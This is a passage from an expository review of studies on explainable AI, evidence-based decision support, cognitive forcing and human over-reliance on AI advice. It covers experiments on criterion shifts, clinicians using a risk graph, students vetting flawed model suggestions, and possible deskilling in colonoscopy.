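2. a recommendation
3. a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty
4. a recommendation and a way to explore other interpretations
5. a way to explore the evidence and its uncertainty, without a recommendation

The groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly. But people can make two kinds of error in this task, overlooking a theme that is present and accepting one that is absent, and equally good scores can contain different mixtures of the two. Signal detection theory describes this with two numbers. Let H be the share of real themes that a person recognises and F the share of absent themes that the person wrongly accepts. Then

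sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F),

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well someone can tell whether a theme is present. A higher criterion means the person needs more evidence before saying yes.

Suppose two forensic analysts judge whether digital files point to a suspect. The first accepts 90% of the real matches and 34% of the false ones, while the second accepts 66% and 10%. If half of the possible matches are real, both analysts are right 78% of the time, and both have a sensitivity of about 1.7. But the first has a criterion of −0.43 and the second 0.43, so the first will accuse more than three times as many innocent people.

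In the experiment, people without AI were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16. This is how the criterion changed with help:

| Help | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration only | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who got a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme, meaning they had a lower criterion. Those who got one but could not explore alternatives also lowered their criterion between the ten practice rounds, in which they learned the right answers, and the ten test rounds. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but no different criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias and that experts are just as susceptible to it, though none of the participants they count as experts was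 a professional making decisions in their own field.

Whether the shift is a bias is debatable. If themes are present half the time and both errors are equally bad, the ideal criterion is 0. People without AI had a criterion far above 0, so recommendations moved them in the right direction. The shift may have occurred because the AI's output indicated themes more readily than people did, so anyone who followed it would accept more themes too. A lower criterion is harmful where false accusations are worse than missed suspects, but helpful where a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary test.

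A plain recommendation and exploration alone differ by only 0.10, which could well be due to chance. The recommendation with an explanation lowered the criterion most, so the contrast there is clearer. Adding an explanation therefore seems to have moved people further from their own standard of evidence, which a comparison of average scores would not have shown.

### What clinicians did with a graph

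*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a team of developers introducing an AI system at a Norwegian hospital. The system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the infant moving. Clinicians usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one to two years old, although earlier treatment is more effective.

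The developers expected clinicians to demand an explanation of how the model worked. The explanation methods they tried did not produce satisfactory results, and the clinicians couldn't say what explanations they would need. So the developers showed them predictions for real infants without explanations and waited for questions. To protect the infants, they did this only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

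For the first infant, the prediction agreed with the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. For the second, the system predicted a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying the same ten seconds of video. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of a video.

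The third infant's overall risk was 8%, but the graph rose towards the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs. The clinicians and the system disagreed seriously about the eighth infant. The system estimated a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

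This system produces a single estimate and doesn't list evidence for and against it, so it doesn't fully match what Miller had in mind. But the clinicians used the graph to find evidence, which they then judged for themselves. Like the heatmaps in the Siemens factory, the graph directed experts to something they could check.

Sporsem and colleagues studied whether clinicians trusted and used the system, not whether their assessments became more accurate. The study covered only three clinicians and nine infants, and two of its authors were also informants. One of those two may profit if the system is sold. The team also warns of an illusion of understanding. A clinician who sees a clenched fist at the moment the graph rises may assume the model reacted to the fist, although the graph doesn't show this. If she believes the model reasons as she does, she may then check its output less carefully,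 or blame herself when her assessment differs from the model's.

### Evidence from the same fallible model

The evidence for each option comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so it can be wrong too. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All of the participants who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high. People can see that a model is uncertain when the evidence makes several options look about equally good, but to notice that it is confidently wrong they need information from outside the model, such as the video the clinicians watched again.

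How much a user can check depends on the form of the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version of the skin cancer tool. A user uploads an image, selects one of seven diagnoses, and sees how strongly each feature of the image counts for or against it. One version names the features, such as "irregular streaks". Another identifies them only by number and shows other images that contain them. A dermatologist could tell from the image whether a lesion has irregular streaks, but not whether the tool gives them the right weight. On 140 test images, both versions were about as accurate as the neural networks they were built on, but the team left testing with doctors to later work.

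Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues use language models to generate the evidence for and against each possible outcome. This allows the approach to be used for questions that have no table of features, but it also makes the evidence harder to trust, because a language model can write a fluent case for almost any option and may invent some of the points.

Evaluative AI also tends to take more work. Miller doubts it would reduce mental effort, and expects many people to prefer a recommendation even if it leads to worse decisions. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but argues that evidence fits the way people already think and gives them more control. Experimental results on the time it takes are mixed. Le's participants took no longer with evidence for every option, but Benk and Miller's took longer when they explored the evidence (48.5 seconds per puzzle)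 than when they got a plain recommendation (28.9 seconds), and were no more accurate. Sporsem and colleagues caution that organisations that buy AI to save time may be disappointed.

A tool can still steer its users when it leaves out the recommendation. Highlighting three of seven diseases implies that the other four are unlikely, so a doctor may overlook the right one if it is among them. People may also be able to work out the hidden recommendation. If all the options were equally likely beforehand, the model's choice is the one with the largest total weight, so anyone can find it by adding up the weights. A user in a hurry may do this and skip the comparison that the tool was supposed to encourage.

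*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an alternative in which the AI starts from the user's preferred answer and highlights only the features that count against it. This resembles what the best trainees did in Rudolph's study. But because the evidence is one-sided, it could also lead people to abandon correct answers, especially if they have little confidence in their own judgement.

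### A network of arguments

Weights of evidence link each observation directly to a hypothesis. Medical reasoning often has more steps, from symptoms to a disease and then to a treatment. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose representing such reasoning as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. In their example, the bottom layer contains symptoms such as a high fever and a cough, the middle layer contains diagnoses such as viral pneumonia and asthma, and the top layer contains treatments. A diagnosis is both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence for or against a treatment.

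Each argument starts with a number between 0 and 1 for how plausible or important it is by itself, and each link has a number for its influence. Software calculates each argument's final strength from its starting value and the strengths of the arguments that support and attack it. If all arguments in the example start at 0.5 and all links have full influence, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, ends at 0.31. These numbers rank the treatments but are not probabilities, so 0.40 does not mean a drug has a 40% chance of working.

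Yin and colleagues list properties that a good ranking should have. For example, new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, equally strong evidence for and against it should cancel out, and two hypotheses with the same evidence should rank equally. Several existing formulas have these properties. It is unclear whether a small change in one number could reverse the order they produce.

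The main attraction is that people can contest the result. A doctor who thinks the cough is unimportant can lower its starting value, and one who knows of an allergy can add it as an argument against a drug. Both can immediately see how the ranking changes. The explanation is also faithful, because the doctor inspects the same network that produces the ranking. Different specialists or AI systems could contribute their own networks for comparison.

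These benefits depend on the network being right. Yin and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the arguments, links and numbers correctly, but acknowledge that extracting them reliably is still a major obstacle. Leonelli's plan to have a language model read benefit claims into a Bayesian network has the same problem. The network can also still double-count two symptoms that amount to one. And if users can change the network, some will add poor or misleading evidence, so the team suggests restricting who may contribute and giving less weight to less trusted sources.

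The proposal includes no experiment with users. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preference, which leaves the decision to the person. But people may fixate on the first option in a ranking just as they do on a recommendation, so an experiment would be particularly useful.

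## Does it help to make people think before they accept advice?

Explanations and lists of evidence only help people who examine them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspect that people seldom do. They start from the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and based on rules of thumb, the other slow, analytical and tiring. Judging each explanation on its content would require slow thinking. Most people avoid that effort and decide whether to follow the AI's advice based on a general impression of its competence. An explanation then improves that impression just by being there, even if nobody reads it.

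The placebo explanations in Eiband's study, which raised trust without giving any information, fit this diagnosis. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) also reports that people trusted an AI more when its recommendations came with explanations. Those people also gave more correct answers, 74% compared with 68%, but this may only be because they followed the AI more often.

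Buçinca and colleagues would make explanations harder to skip, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues would make them easier to check, because they think people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain.

### Four ways to slow people down

The method, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they settle on an answer too early, not because they lack knowledge. Some hospitals therefore use checklists or "diagnostic time-outs", or ask doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative. Interrupting doctors as they decide seems to improve diagnoses more than giving them courses on bias.

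Researchers have tried four versions with AI advice:

- **Advice on request.** The AI's suggestion stays hidden until the person clicks on a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and those who do ask may read it more carefully.
- **Own answer first.** The person decides alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change the answer. A disagreement might make them curious about the AI's reasons.
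- **A delay.** The person has to wait for the suggestion, and may form an opinion in the meantime.
- **Explanation without a recommendation.** The person gets relevant facts and has to work out which answer they support.

### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

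Each participant worked with two designs. One design offered no AI, some showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others used forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Where forcing involved a delay, participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
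| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice made people's results much worse, and forcing them to think before accepting it undid a little under half of that harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But forcing did not improve people's results across all the meals, and they still did worse than the AI would have alone.

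Forcing people to think helped a lot when the AI's suggestion was wrong but made no difference overall, so people must have found fewer right answers when the AI was right. By a rough estimate from the table, they found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals if they saw the explanation at once, and in about 67% with forcing. If these figures are correct, forcing would start to do more harm than good once the AI was right in more than about 80% of cases.

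The experiment is also a reason to distrust some favourable results from tests of explanations. Many tests, including some that DARPA planned, ask people to predict what the AI will do. People have to study the explanation to do this, so Buçinca and colleagues regard the task itself as a strong form of cognitive forcing. An explanation that does well in such a test may not help someone who is busy making their own decision.

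### Who benefited, and who minded

The team also split participants into two halves by "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more, but only from 3% to 6% in the other half, an increase that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs mainly help people who already do well. Their data are less clear, because both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

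They also report that people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is that participants who trusted or liked the system they were using tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could occur with any design, since people who trust an AI will follow its advice even when it is wrong. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex but not more difficult to work with, and they did not like or trust them significantly less. Participants who enjoyed thinking did like and trust these designs less, although they benefited at least as much as the others.

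### Attention leaves a trace

Buçinca and colleagues recorded decisions, which don't show whether anyone thought about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) checked this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by looking for learning, because people who think about an explanation should learn from it and be able to use what they learned later without help.

Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact mattered in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with help and the third without help again. The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible,

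(later score − first score) / (1 − first score),

so someone who went from 40% to 70% scored 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the change by the first score instead. They ran three experiments, each with a different kind of help from a simulated AI. The last column shows how much the same people learned about other facts when they heard only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | People | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning without the AI |
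|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while the help was available. Of the three, only the explanation without a recommendation taught them anything, and a repeat of that experiment with new participants found the same result. The explanations themselves were good enough to learn from, since people who got the same sentences as feedback on their own answers learned about as much as people who saw only the AI's explanation.

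Gajos and Mamykina did not expect the second design to fail, because answering first had reduced over-reliance in the carbohydrate experiment. They suggest that people who commit to an answer may think harder about what they already know, then accept or reject the AI's answer without combining it with their own knowledge. If so, this design makes people more independent of the AI but no better at judging its answers.

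Because the AI was always right, the experiment can't show what people learn from a wrong explanation. It measured learning only within a session of a few minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Once again, people who enjoyed thinking benefited more from the explanation alone. The explanations were also unusually easy to use, because someone who reads that avocados are fatty only has to look for the avocado. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence for a hidden house price was much harder to use.

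### Questions instead of statements

An AI can also leave the conclusion to the user by asking a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. One example, reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, was the claim that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity. The evidence given was that a British equality bill from 2010 was repealed. An ordinary explanation would tell the reader that one case doesn't prove a general rule. In the questioning version, the AI asked whether the failure of one bill means no other government action could succeed.

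MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people recognised flawed statements better when AI asked them questions than when they got explanations or no help, even though the explanations came from a system that was always correct. They also became keener to look for more information before deciding.

However, the reported gain is for flawed statements, and asking "does it follow?" encourages people to answer no. Someone who became suspicious of every argument would also catch more flawed ones. A tool of this kind therefore needs testing on sound arguments too, and with an AI that sometimes asks misleading questions.

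### Making students give reasons

An experiment from September 2026 (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, *Think Before You Accept*) did include good and bad advice. Students in a data science course at an American university spent up to 20 minutes writing a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed it to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. The flawed ones cited an invented theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed an unsuitable structure.

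In the main comparison, half of the 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to write a brief reason.

| | Click only | Click and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

This is a better result than Buçinca's because students accepted fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. Making them decide on each suggestion separately was not enough on its own. A third group could accept everything at once, as in most commercial writing tools, and 32% did so, about the same share as in the group that had to click eight times.

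The reasons students gave were often weak. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some pasted the same sentence several times. Even correct decisions could rest on poor reasons. Many students who rejected the invented theory did so because it contradicted their argument, which would also lead them to reject good criticism. Only 14 mentioned that the theory might be false.

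Tao and colleagues can't say whether the writing itself helped or just the extra time it took. Being asked for a reason might also have warned students that something was wrong, though they would then probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. The team did not check whether the revised proposals were better.

### Arguing with the AI

The AI doesn't respond to what the person thinks in any of these designs. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems, which found that explanations that adapt to the user through interaction helped understanding the most but were used the least. Language models make this kind of interaction easier to build.

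Shuai Ma and colleagues proposed a version called human-AI deliberation in 2024. They tested it on graduate admissions, where people estimated an applicant's chances. The person and the AI each indicate how much factors such as grades or recommendation letters count for or against the applicant. They then discuss where they differ, and both can revise their assessments. A language model conducts the conversation, but the AI's estimates come from a separate prediction model, which keeps the language model from inventing its own arguments.

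People made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than they did with a conventional assistant that explained its recommendations. The team called its evaluation exploratory, and the design changes several things at once, so splitting the judgement into separate points may have helped more than the conversation did. People may also give in to whoever argues more fluently, since written explanations from language models have made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

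### Experts who stop listening

The studies of meals and proposals involved laypeople and students. Experts can instead rely too little on an AI. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Le and colleagues conclude from this and another study of radiologists that experts who answer first make less use of an AI's advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

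This fits what Gajos and Mamykina suspect about answering first. A layperson who would otherwise copy the AI can benefit from a push towards their own judgement, but an expert may not need one. The American radiologists in Senoner's experiment already overruled many of the AI's correct all-clears, and making them answer first might well have caused more of these false alarms. Microsoft warns designers that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises them to test each one with the system's real users.

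Forcing people to think also takes time. In Tao's experiment, excluding students who accepted everything, the median student needed about two minutes for the eight decisions with clicks alone and five minutes with written reasons. A 30-second delay may be manageable in an experiment with two dozen meals, but a doctor who sees 60 scans a day would spend half an hour waiting.

### Skill after the AI is switched off

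People who always accept advice might also lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before and after its introduction.

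Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, so the result can't be explained by beginners who never learned to search properly.

But the study was observational. The two groups were different patients, and there were no centres without the software for comparison. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than without it in the first. In trials, such software usually raises detection, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed.

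Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less attentively when none could appear. Patients would be harmed either way, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The study didn't compare different ways of presenting the AI's findings, so it can't show whether forcing would have prevented the decline. Gajos and Mamykina's result is somewhat encouraging, but remembering a fact about avocados for a few minutes is very different from keeping up a skill for years.

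### Where the effort pays

Forcing people to think takes time with every suggestion but prevents harm only when the advice is wrong. In Tao's experiment, writing down reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion and lowered the acceptance of flawed ones by 24 percentage points. Half the suggestions were flawed, so students spent roughly three minutes for each flawed change they avoided. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and everything else stayed the same, they would spend about half an hour. That may be worthwhile for a diagnosis or the central argument of a thesis, but hardly for punctuation.

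The person also needs some way to find the error. When asked to justify citing an invented theory, a student who knows the literature can recognise that it is invented, while one who doesn't may write a confident reason for accepting it. More thought achieves little where nobody can check the answer in time, as with bail predictions.

The effort is easier to justify for people who are learning, because they gain something even if the decision gets no better. The evidence supports giving trainees an explanation and letting them draw the conclusion. Requiring experienced professionals to give their own answer first is probably a mistake if they already tend to overrule a good system, unless the purpose is to keep them in practice.

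Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where software predicts that it will improve the decision, for instance because the AI's confidence is low. This would avoid most of the extra time and annoyance, but it would miss cases where the AI is wrong with high confidence. To catch some of these, a hospital could also require doctors to read a random sample of apparently easy cases without help.
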